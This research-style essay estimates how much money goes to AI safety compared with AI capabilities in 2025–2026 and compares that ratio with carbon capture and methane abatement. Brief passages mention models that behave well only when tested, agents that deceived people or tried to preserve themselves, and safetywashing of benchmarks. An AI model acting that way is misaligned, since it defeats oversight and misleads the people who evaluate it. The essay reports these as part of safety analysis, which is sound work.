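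Spending on computing could matter more than any of this, and McAleese's method barely captures it. His multiplier comes from non-profits, which can afford little computing, whereas a safety team inside a developer may train and test models on the company's own chips. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If safety research used just 1% of that, it would be $73 million, slightly more than the $71 million that the staff method gives for all 119 people. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (Indian Express, 2026) reports another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 1% would be about $180 million for the year.

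Nobody outside the AI companies knows what percentage of their spending goes to safety. Much of Anthropic's spending goes to running Claude for customers. Announced percentages aren't much help either. Mint reports that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team in 2023, then dissolved the team within a year.

The central estimate uses 1% as safety's share of computing spending, and the high estimate uses 3.4%, the safety share of staff in Glass.ai's count. Both use a combined computing bill of $29 billion in 2025 and $72 billion in 2026, based on the crude assumption that each of the four developers spends as much as Anthropic. The low estimate uses McAleese's 105 people and adds no computing beyond what his multiplier covers.

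This assumption accounts for $290 million of the central total for 2025 and $720 million for 2026, so much of the apparent growth in developers' safety spending comes from applying a fixed percentage to a growing bill. If the real share were 5%, the 2026 central total would be about $5.1 billion, above the high estimate.

### Governments and universities

McAleese's 2025 lists include 75 people at the UK institute, 10 at its American equivalent and 50 at the European AI Office. These 135 people would cost about $40 million a year at $300,000 each, half the cost of a safety researcher at an AI developer. This is the low estimate because it leaves out grants, computing and smaller institutes.

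The high estimate comes from EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an unverified wiki page that puts government programmes at about $160 million. Its list of countries shows how multi-year budgets can end up in annual totals. It gives $50 million for Canada's safety institute, which Canada announced as a five-year budget. The central figure of $100 million is the midpoint.

University spending is small if one counts only research that is aimed at advanced AI and not already paid for by philanthropic funders. McAleese's best guess in 2023 was $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. He added $10 million for a two-year programme at the US National Science Foundation, a quarter of which was Open Philanthropy's money. His 2025 list has about 130 people in university groups. At $100,000 each, they would cost $13 million, some of which philanthropic funders already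 cover.

Universities do a great deal of research on making AI systems robust and understandable. Some people in effective altruism argue that this research, even heavily discounted, contributes about as much to safety as the movement's own funding does. Counting it that way would make the 2025 total much larger, adding around $400 million.

Staff numbers provide a rough check on these totals. McAleese estimated that 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025 across all kinds of organisation. At $300,000 each, they would cost $330 million, close to the low total of $320 million. The two figures should be close because both use a narrow definition and leave out most computing. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives $700 million to $1.25 billion, a range that includes the central total. But the same wiki's other page gives $250 million to $400 million, so the wiki supports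 the central total only weakly.

### What counts as safety work

The two staff counts differ partly because they define safety work differently. McAleese counted work on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Glass.ai also counted people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. McAleese's definition is better for a donor worried about catastrophe. But a ratio meant to describe how responsibly the industry behaves should include work on ordinary harms, since the public bears those too.

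Training models to follow instructions is harder to classify. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people preferred in comparisons. McAleese cites it as one of OpenAI's contributions to safety. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, so companies would pay for it even if nobody worried about safety. Counting all such training would add a large part of product development to mitigating spending, but some of it does make models less likely to cause harm, so leaving it all out would also be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to count research on problems that customers wouldn't notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, and to leave out routine training for each new product.

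The total should include evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. They don't make a model safer on their own, but developers and governments use them to decide which protections it needs. Leaving them out would remove about 100 of the 600 technical researchers on McAleese's list, mostly at the UK institute and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research.

Security spending is harder to classify. Stopping thieves from copying a dangerous model reduces the risk of catastrophe, so it should count, but protecting passwords and payment systems should not, because every software company does that. A company's accounts are unlikely to separate the two.

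Some people would go much further and count a developer's entire budget as safety spending. For Alphabet, which owns Google, that would be $203 billion in operating expenses in 2022. Supporters of this approach could argue that the company presumably wants to avoid a global catastrophe and that its programmers try to make software do what people want, so the count should not be limited to staff with "safety" or "alignment" in their job titles.

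The usual reply is that people who work on catastrophic risk do very different work from a random sample of Google's staff. Only a few dozen of Google's staff worked on technical safety at Google DeepMind, and the rest would have built much the same products if nobody had worried about AI risk. The broad definition would also let any industry count its whole budget as safety spending. AI's ratio would then be 1:1 however dangerous AI became, so the ratio would be uninformative. The argument for the broad definition still gives some reason not to count by job title, because an engineer who fixes a dangerous flaw reduces risk whatever the job is called.

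### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish safety work from ordinary progress in AI. They gathered the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability and used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to condense each model's scores into a single measure of general capability. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability.

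Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. For example, a developer could improve its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, just by building a larger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Other benchmarks, including tests of bias and of whether models flatter the user, had little or no positive correlation with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models looked less safe.

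Even within one topic, the choice of measure could change whether scores improved with capability. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, improved with capability because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, was largely independent of capability.

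This suggests that a count of safety spending should exclude work whose only result is a better score on a benchmark that general progress would have raised anyway. But the test isn't enough to classify spending, because a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular project achieved, and some research improves both safety and capability. A problem can also be independent of capability without being important.

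Some of the same researchers later built the MASK benchmark (2025) to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It elicits a model's beliefs, then pressures the model to contradict them. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Spending to raise MASK scores is therefore easier to defend as safety spending than spending to raise TruthfulQA scores.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 forum post, instead measures the safety share of everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published. Publications are a poor guide to spending, because a short paper counts as much as a project that used thousands of chips, and companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret. Safety's share of publications is therefore probably higher than its share of spending.

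### New money from AI company shares

Philanthropic funding could soon grow far beyond the 2026 figures. Anthropic began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the wealth created by leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to charitable giving.

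AI safety will receive only part of this, and not immediately. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and donors have many other causes to choose from.

In July 2026, Chuzeville estimated how much funding AI safety will receive from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, the only funders the model covers. The model starts with their total wealth and reduces it to account for how much they can sell, how quickly they will give it away and what share will go to strict AI safety. In the base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly level until 2035. Chuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and the result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. For example, if the founders owned one more percentage point of Anthropic, annual funding would rise by about $326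 million.

The model predates Anthropic's share sale and values the founders' charitable wealth at $78 billion. Changing that figure alone to the $112 billion pledge would raise the model's estimate of annual funding to about $8.4 billion.

The field may not be able to spend that much well. Chuzeville estimates that it could responsibly use $0.92 billion in 2028, and that about $20 billion would build up unspent by 2032 before capacity caught up in 2033. The 2028 limit is well below the $1.8 billion that funders expect to award in 2026, partly because Chuzeville and the funders define spending differently. Chuzeville's 2025 baseline is only 40% of the funders' own total. Scaling up the 2028 limit to match gives about $2.3 billion, so on the funders' definition the field may already be close to its limit.

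Pledges, grants and spending could differ by billions of dollars. Years before researchers could use the money, someone who counts pledges or grants would conclude that AI safety was no longer neglected.

### When AI does the research

Chuzeville's limits depend heavily on how many skilled people the field can recruit and train. They would loosen if AI systems could do much of the research, because funders could then buy computing instead of waiting for new researchers to finish training. The OpenAI team that was promised 20% of the company's computing planned to do this by building an automated alignment researcher, a system able to study how to make AI follow human intentions, and running it on a very large scale.

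Automation makes staff counts a worse guide to spending. If a researcher who costs $600,000 a year starts using another $600,000 of computing a year to run AI agents, spending doubles, but McAleese's estimate, which is based on staff counts, would still be $600,000. Spending also becomes harder to compare across organizations, because a developer can run an experiment on its own model at cost, while a university would pay the retail price for the same experiment.

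If AI agents improve, each dollar will buy more research. Spending totals would then understate the growth in safety work, just as they understate the growth in solar power when panel prices fall. Unlike cheaper panels, better agents can help both sides of the ratio, since they can also speed up work on capabilities. If they double what a dollar buys on both sides, safety research will progress faster but will not catch up with capabilities research.

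It is also unclear how to classify the cost of building the agents. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. A system built for that purpose could also do safety research, but the company would have built it anyway, so its development cost counts as driving spending. Only the cost of running it on safety problems counts as mitigating spending.

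## Counting what drives AI risk, and the ratio that results

For each dollar spent on AI safety in 2026, the largest technology companies will spend about $330 on data centres and other long-lived assets. The ratio is much smaller under narrower measures of the spending that drives AI risk. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, will spend about $94 in total for each safety dollar. That includes about $21 on computing for research and training, and less than $2 on pay for the researchers who make the models more capable.

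| What counts as driving spending | 2026 estimate ($ billion) | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | 730 | The companies' own plans |
| All spending by four frontier developers | 210 | Anthropic's accounts, multiplied by four |
| Their computing for research and training | 47 | An estimate for Anthropic, multiplied by four |
| Pay for their capabilities researchers | 4 | Mostly guesswork |

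Three of the four rows depend on Anthropic because of its share prospectus, which *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes as the clearest view yet of what frontier AI costs.

### Capital spending by technology companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure (capex) in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the likely total for the year at close to $750 billion.

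In January the four companies were planning about $640 billion of capex. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, which Fitzgerald calculates was 84% of their capex for all of 2024. That implies about $250 billion for 2024, so their annual capex has nearly tripled in two years.

The IEA reports that five technology companies now spend more on capex than the world invests in oil and gas production. This appears to be true only from 2026. The largest technology companies spent about $400 billion in 2025, less than the nearly $570 billion the IEA expected oil and gas companies to spend on finding and extracting fuel that year. But the IEA expects the technology companies' capex to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion.

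The four companies' capex is already about 60% of the $1.2 trillion the world invests in all fossil fuels, and it could roughly match that total in 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for the largest data-centre companies that year.

Much of this money has little to do with frontier models. Amazon's capex includes warehouses, and cloud data centres run payroll systems and websites as well as AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, including 10% to 15% used by OpenAI.

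The four-company total also omits some spending on frontier AI. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, has planned $88.1 billion of capex for 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Including SpaceX would bring the total to about $820 billion, although some of SpaceX's planned spending is presumably for rockets.

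Chinese companies add relatively little to the total. In 2026 they will invest less than a tenth as much in data centres as American companies, according to forecasts in Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI*. Yet K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scores 95% as high on common benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable 5, which suggests that capital spending is a poor guide to how capable a country's models are. This may be partly because Chinese firms train their models on the outputs of American ones, as critics allege. If so, American spending is also paying for some of China's progress.

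### Everything frontier developers spend

Anthropic spent about $12.65 billion in 2025. This is the sum of its $4.59 billion revenue and $8.06 billion operating loss, both from CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The same calculation gives $17 billion for the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's operating expenses then rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic will spend about $52 billion in 2026, four times as much as in 2025.

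Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more AI development. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The company also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, which counts here as spending that drives AI risk, even though some of the donations may end up funding AI safety.

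Anthropic's filings contain two much larger numbers that readers could easily mistake for annual spending. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. About $94.3 billion of that is an accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors can convert into shares gained value as Anthropic's valuation rose. The company spent about $34.5 billion on operations in those nine months.

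Anthropic has also committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Some payments run as late as 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. But that is still more than Anthropic's entire spending in 2026, so its annual costs will probably continue to grow quickly.

The estimate of developers' safety spending assumed that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each have the same computing bill as Anthropic. Applying that assumption to all spending gives about $51 billion for the four developers in 2025 and $210 billion in 2026. The assumption is crude, and the 2026 figure is especially uncertain because Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier.

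### Computing for research and training

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and most of it went to developing and testing models rather than serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracted the $2.38 billion cost of serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for research, training and the company's own use of Claude. The company's own use includes ordinary office work, so the $5.93 billion isn't purely research.

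Doubling $5.93 billion to cover the full year and multiplying by four developers gives $47 billion. The true figure is probably higher because computing costs have been rising through the year. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, which implies that it spent about $5.6 billion, up from $3.4 billion in the first. If computing also explains most of the third-quarter rise in expenses, it cost about $10 billion that quarter. If the third and fourth quarters both stay at that level and the same share goes to research, the four developers would spend about $77 billion in 2026.

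Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. These estimates rely on press reports from before the prospectus, but their sum of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.3 billion total reported since. Multiplying the $4.1 billion by four gives about $16 billion for 2025.

Counting only the final training run that produces each model would miss most of the work. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research computing at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest of a research budget covers work such as experiments and training runs for models the developer never releases.

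### Pay for capabilities researchers

Frontier developers don't publish what they pay capabilities researchers, who work on making models more capable. The closest figure covers all of Anthropic's staff. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) reports that the company recorded $1.2 billion of pay in shares in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Even divided among all of the roughly 5,300 employees thezvi gives for September, the half-year figure is more than $400,000 per person, before salary.

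These amounts leave out restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive after working for a set time. Anthropic will start recording their cost in the quarter when it completes its share sale. If it had started at the end of June, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once, and it expects to record another $23.7 billion over about the next two years. Its reported spending will therefore jump even if its researchers do the same work.

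The four developers have more than 11,000 employees, according to the outside count of safety staff. If a third of them work on capabilities and each costs $1 million a year, their pay comes to about $4 billion. The one-third share is a guess. At the safety estimate's $600,000 per person, the total would be $2.2 billion, while the new stock awards could push the true figure well above $4 billion.

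### Why the totals can't be added together

The four totals overlap, so adding them would count much of the same spending more than once. Developers' spending already includes their research computing and researchers' pay. Much of it is also rent for data centres built with other companies' capex. Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $110 billion to Amazon, $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years.

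Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $10 billion and rents it to an AI developer for $2.5 billion a year over five years. The capex total includes $10 billion up front, and the developer's accounts show $12.5 billion in rent over five years. Adding the two would give $22.5 billion for a single data centre.

Amazon and Google may get back some of their investment in Anthropic as rent. CNA reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic can spend that money on renting their data centres.

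These totals also include some safety spending. Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and doesn't disclose how it divides computing between training, research and serving customers. The $5.93 billion for research therefore includes safety experiments, which should count as safety spending instead. If safety uses 1% of developers' computing, as the central estimate assumes, moving it to the safety side of the ratio would lower the $47 billion total by less than 2%. If safety's share were 10%, the total would fall by about 15%.

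### Whether serving customers drives risk

Most of the difference between the narrow and wide totals is money for running AI models and other software for customers. Counting it as spending that drives AI risk makes safety spending look far smaller by comparison.

One reason to leave out spending on serving customers is that it pays for running models that already exist. Someone who mainly worries about losing control of a future, more powerful model might reasonably think that giving a million more people access to today's model adds little to the danger. Serving customers can even slow research in the short run. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it has, so the chips that serve them are unavailable for training the next model.

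But customers also pay for the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. Even the lower share comes to about $10.8 billion, well above the $5.93 billion estimate for research, training and internal use. Chips that a company buys to serve customers can also be used later to train new models.

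Competition strengthens this link. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over the next five years. Developers will have to make a profit on that investment, and Mills argues that this means outpacing their competitors. Wider use also creates risks, since each new user could misuse a model.

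The argument from revenue is weaker for the companies that own the data centres. Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they invested more cash than their operations brought in. Business Standard reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Investors are paying for some of the expansion for now, though largely because they expect customers to pay for it later.

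On balance, the computing that developers use to serve customers should count, because few investors would fund research on this scale if nobody bought the results. Including it changes the central safety-to-capabilities ratio modestly, from 1:21 with research and training computing alone to 1:32 with all of the developers' computing. The capex total also includes many data centres that there is much less reason to count, such as those that run airline booking systems.

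### The ratio for 2026

The table below compares the low, central and high estimates of safety spending with each measure of driving spending.

| Driving spending | Low safety estimate ($0.57 billion) | Central estimate ($2.23 billion) | High estimate ($4.68 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' capex ($730 billion) | 1:1,300 | 1:330 | 1:160 |
| Frontier developers' total spending ($210 billion) | 1:370 | 1:94 | 1:45 |
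| Their research and training computing ($47 billion) | 1:82 | 1:21 | 1:10 |
| Capabilities researchers' pay ($4 billion) | 1:7 | 1:1.8 | 1.2:1 |

The ratio differs by a factor of about 1,500 between opposite corners of the table. The choice of which spending to count as driving AI risk accounts for a factor of about 180, and uncertainty about safety spending for a factor of about eight. Better data on safety budgets would therefore narrow this range much less than agreement on what to compare them with.

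Developers' total spending is the best single measure for a ratio about frontier AI, because it includes the rent developers pay for data centres and leaves out data centres that serve only other businesses. The central ratio on that measure is 1:94. The 1.2:1 ratio in the bottom row is the least meaningful in the table, because it compares all safety spending, including computing and offices, with researchers' pay alone.

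The choice also determines whether AI safety seems to be catching up. Measured against capex, safety spending gained slightly, with the central ratio going from about 1:380 in 2025 to 1:330 in 2026. Measured against developers' total spending, it fell by nearly half, from about 1:49 to 1:94. Both trends are uncertain because they rely on projected safety grants for 2026, and the second also assumes that three other companies grew as fast as Anthropic.

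Mixing years can also change the result. Comparing the $1.04 billion spent on safety in 2025 with the $730 billion of capex planned for 2026 gives a ratio of about 1:700. Using 2026 figures for both makes the gap less than half as large. The mistake is easy to make because companies announce their capex plans in advance, while estimates of safety spending tend to come out later.

Because the central safety estimate is partly a fixed share of developers' computing, a larger computing bill raises both sides of the ratio. If research and training computing came to $77 billion instead of $47 billion, the central safety estimate would rise to about $2.7 billion, and the ratio would go from 1:21 to about 1:29. The ratio also can't show what share of their computing developers devote to safety, because the calculation assumes that share.

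### Published ratios since 2017

Published ratios range from about 1:30 to 1:10,000, and much of the difference comes from what people counted. The most extreme figure is attributed to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

| Source | Year | Safety side | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | 2017 | Funding for AI safety research | Funding for AI research | about 1:100 |
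| Russell, according to EA Crux Project | Undated | Probably public-sector safety research, about $10 million | Probably companies' spending on artificial general intelligence, over $100 billion | 1:10,000 |
| Glass.ai's staff count | 2026 | 373 full-time safety staff | The rest of more than 11,000 employees | about 1:30 |

The earliest of the three appeared in a February 2017 comment on the forum thread *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend*. The commenter wrote that AI research had "something like 100 times as much funding" as AI safety research, and thought it would be strange for a project to put only 1% of its effort into making sure it did what it should. The comment gave no dollar amounts. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated safety spending that year at $9 million, so a ratio of 1:100 would put AI research spending worldwide at only $900 million. That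 seems low, so the real gap was probably wider.

The commenter's ratio happens to be close to today's 1:94 for developers' total spending, even though safety spending is now about 250 times the 2017 estimate. The two ratios use different measures of the spending that drives AI risk.

The 1:10,000 figure is harder to trace. EA Crux Project, the unverified wiki behind some of the government spending estimates, credits it to Russell without defining either side of the ratio. Directly below, the wiki compares more than $100 billion in company spending on building artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work) with about $10 million in public-sector spending on safety research. Those amounts give 1:10,000, so they are probably what the ratio compares. Because the attribution is second-hand, it is weak evidence of what Russell said or when he first said it.

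The $10 million figure conflicts with the wiki's list of government programmes, which gives that amount for the American institute alone. Using the list's total of about $160 million would change the ratio to about 1:630. That total is too high for a single year because it includes multi-year budgets, but the right figure is still well above $10 million.

The 1:10,000 ratio is still roughly right for government safety spending compared with technology companies' capex. The central estimate of $100 million for governments gives 1:7,300 in 2026. But 1:10,000 is wrong as a ratio for all AI safety spending, because even the lowest estimate of safety spending and the widest measure of spending that drives AI risk give only 1:1,300.

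Glass.ai's count, published in March 2026, is recent enough to use, but it compares people rather than money. It also compares safety staff with all other employees, including accountants and sales staff. Comparing them with only capabilities researchers would narrow the gap, perhaps to about 1:10 if those researchers make up a third of all employees.

These ratios sometimes appear alongside a comparison of actual spending with the amount worth spending. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) makes this comparison for AI safety, using a figure that the economist Charles Jones calculates. American policymakers are willing to spend roughly $10 million to save one life, so Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person. He concludes that the United States should spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year on AI safety, even if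 it cares only about people alive today.

The amount Jones recommends for the United States alone is 130 to 670 times the central estimate of world safety spending in 2026. It is more than 1,000 times world spending only if one compares the top of his range with the low estimate of safety spending. His benchmark depends on how dangerous AI is and how well safety spending works, so more data-centre construction would change it only by changing the danger or the effectiveness of the spending.

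## Matching like with like

A solar farm can replace a coal plant because it supplies the same electricity. AI safety research usually accompanies a more capable model, as a chimney filter accompanies a coal plant, and doesn't replace the model. The clean-to-fossil ratio of 1.8:1 and the safety-to-capabilities ratio of 1:94 therefore compare different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which problem the world takes more seriously.

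Mitigating spending can work in three ways. A substitute provides the same service without the harm, as solar power does. A safeguard makes the harmful activity safer while it continues. Most AI safety research is a safeguard, and so is carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it leaves a chimney and stores it underground. An opponent competes directly with driving spending over a single outcome, such as a vote on a new law.

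Both causes have examples of substitutes and safeguards. The AI ratios for both below use the estimate of $210 billion for frontier developers' total spending in 2026.

| How the money works | Energy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Clean energy and fossil fuels, 1.8:1 | "Scientist AI" and frontier developers, about 1:1,000 at most |
| Safeguard | Carbon capture and fossil fuels, about 1:230 | AI safety and frontier developers, 1:94 |
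| Opponent | Climate lobbying and fossil fuel lobbying | Political groups for and against AI regulation, about 1:1.75 |

The usual comparison sets spending on clean energy, which is a substitute for fossil fuels, against spending on AI safety, which is a safeguard on AI. The two causes look similarly neglected if we compare spending on safeguards in both fields, but the gap between them is even larger than the headline ratios suggest if we compare spending on substitutes.

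### Carbon capture and methane leaks

The world invested just over $5 billion in carbon capture in 2025, according to the IEA, and about $1.15 trillion in fossil fuels. That is a ratio of about 1:230, or 1:240 against the $1.2 trillion of fossil investment expected in 2026. The ratio for AI safety spending is 1:94 against developers' total spending and 1:330 against technology companies' capex, so the carbon capture ratio falls between the two.

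AI is therefore not the only field that spends a small share on safety. Carbon capture, the main technology for making fossil fuels safer, receives a similarly small share, even though the fossil fuel industry is much older and its harms are far better documented. The true share may be even smaller, because the $5 billion also covers capture at biofuel plants and machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air. On the other hand, much of the fossil total pays for wells and mines, where little of the carbon dioxide is released. Comparing the $5 billion with only the nearly $200 billion going to fossil-fuel power plants would give a ratio of about 1:40. The choice of which spending to count as driving the harm matters as much here as it does for AI.

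In carbon capture, as in AI safety, promises exceed spending. Investment in 2025 was 17 times what it was in 2020, but about 90% of announced projects had not yet secured financing. Governments have earmarked more than $50 billion for carbon capture over the past three years, about ten times what the world invested in it in 2025.

The IEA says progress has been slow because storing carbon dioxide has no natural market, so projects depend on government policy. A solar farm earns money by selling electricity, while a carbon capture plant mostly adds costs to something that already works. Much AI safety research has the same problem, because customers won't pay extra to fix flaws they can't see. Very low ratios may be normal for safeguards of this kind in any industry.

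But the same ratio is more worrying for AI. The world won't need to spend much on carbon capture if clean energy replaces most fossil fuels. AI has almost no equivalent of clean energy, so nearly all the reduction in risk has to come from safeguards.

Methane leaks offer a second comparison. Methane is the main component of natural gas, and over 20 years it warms the planet more than 80 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Repairing a leaky pipeline is clearly a safeguard, since the pipeline goes on carrying gas.

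*Landscape of Methane Abatement Finance 2023* (De Aragão Fernandes, Naran and colleagues, 2023) traced $13.7 billion a year spent on cutting methane in 2021 and 2022. Nearly all of it went to farming and waste projects, such as turning manure into energy, and only $10.6 million went to cutting methane from fossil fuels. Fossil fuel investment was then above $1 trillion a year, so the ratio of fossil fuel methane spending to fossil fuel investment would be lower than 1:90,000.

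That ratio is almost certainly wrong, because de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues found hardly any data on what fossil fuel companies spend. They noted that spending on methane is hard to separate from a company's ordinary running costs. Spending on AI safety is hard to separate for the same reason when developers say that safety is part of every team's job.

The amount companies would need to spend is better known. IEA's *Making a business case for methane abatement* estimates that cutting methane from fossil fuels by 75% would take about $28 billion a year until 2035, including $21 billion of capital expenditure. Fossil investment is $1.2 trillion, so companies could make this cut with a methane-to-fossil investment ratio of about 1:57.

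So a very lopsided spending ratio can be good enough if the safeguard is cheap, and 1:94 doesn't prove on its own that AI safety is underfunded. But engineers know how to fix a leak and roughly what it costs, while AI safety has no comparable list of known fixes.

In its methodology note, the IEA counts carbon capture as low-emissions investment but methane abatement as fossil fuel supply. An oil company that repairs its pipelines to stop methane leaks therefore slightly lowers the clean-to-fossil ratio. If the industry spent the full $21 billion a year on abatement on top of its current investment, the ratio would fall from 1.81:1 to 1.78:1, even though the climate would benefit.

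### A possible substitute for AI agents

The AI equivalent of clean energy would be a different kind of system that gave people what they want from frontier models without the danger. Tools that do one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, are partial substitutes. A more ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, the project of the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Leading companies are trying to build agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. In experiments, agents have already deceived people or tried to preserve themselves, though nobody gave them these goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a non-agentic system instead, which explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

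LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, describes how this might work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Today's models learn by imitating human writing and then by earning rewards for answers people approve of. LawZero argues that both steps can give a model unintended goals, because it may copy human drives or learn to seek approval.

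Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone made a claim, without assuming that the claim is correct. Training would reward it for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens after people act on its answers, so it would have no incentive to give a false prediction to bring about some result. Separate code that people can inspect would handle any web searches or tool use the wider system needed. A guardrail would withhold answers it rated too risky.

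Bengio's team also offers a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which nothing in the training encourages. The argument holds only if its conditions are met, and the method would still have to be turned into a product that can compete with frontier models.

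LawZero began with $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that it had raised more than $35 million by August 2025. In September 2026, LawZero announced a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and €100 million from Germany.

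At 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the commitment is about US$215 million. Its ratio to frontier developers' total spending would be about 1:1,000 if it were all spent in 2026, or about 1:4,900 if it were spread over five years. Spending on other safer designs would add to the substitute side, but it would have to be a thousand times the commitment to match what developers spend, and nearly twice that to match the clean-to-fossil spending ratio.

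Some of the commitment also serves purposes other than safety. It will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin, and the ministers announcing it talked about jobs and technological sovereignty as well as risk. Clean energy spending has mixed purposes too, so this is no reason to exclude the money. But the governments might have funded a Canadian AI laboratory even if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

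The main objection to calling Scientist AI a substitute is that it may not deliver the same service. Households get the same electricity from coal or sunlight, but a company that pays an agent to write and test software would notice if it could only answer questions. LawZero's separate code for taking actions might close the gap, but the more freely that code acts on the predictions, the more the system resembles an agent. The system's safety would then depend on the code and the guardrail as well as on the honest predictor.

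Clean energy was also an imperfect substitute at first. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and the world now spends about $650 billion a year on grids and storage, partly to make up for this. Scientist AI might likewise be suitable for some uses long before others. Research is a plausible early use, since scientists often want an explanation or a forecast and can run the experiments themselves.

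Even a good substitute reduces harm only if people use it instead of the dangerous product, which is why record spending on clean energy has not yet made emissions fall. Similarly, developers could sell agents alongside Scientist AI, and some might use its scientific predictions to build better agents. Bengio and his colleagues therefore also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail on agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if the probability is too high.

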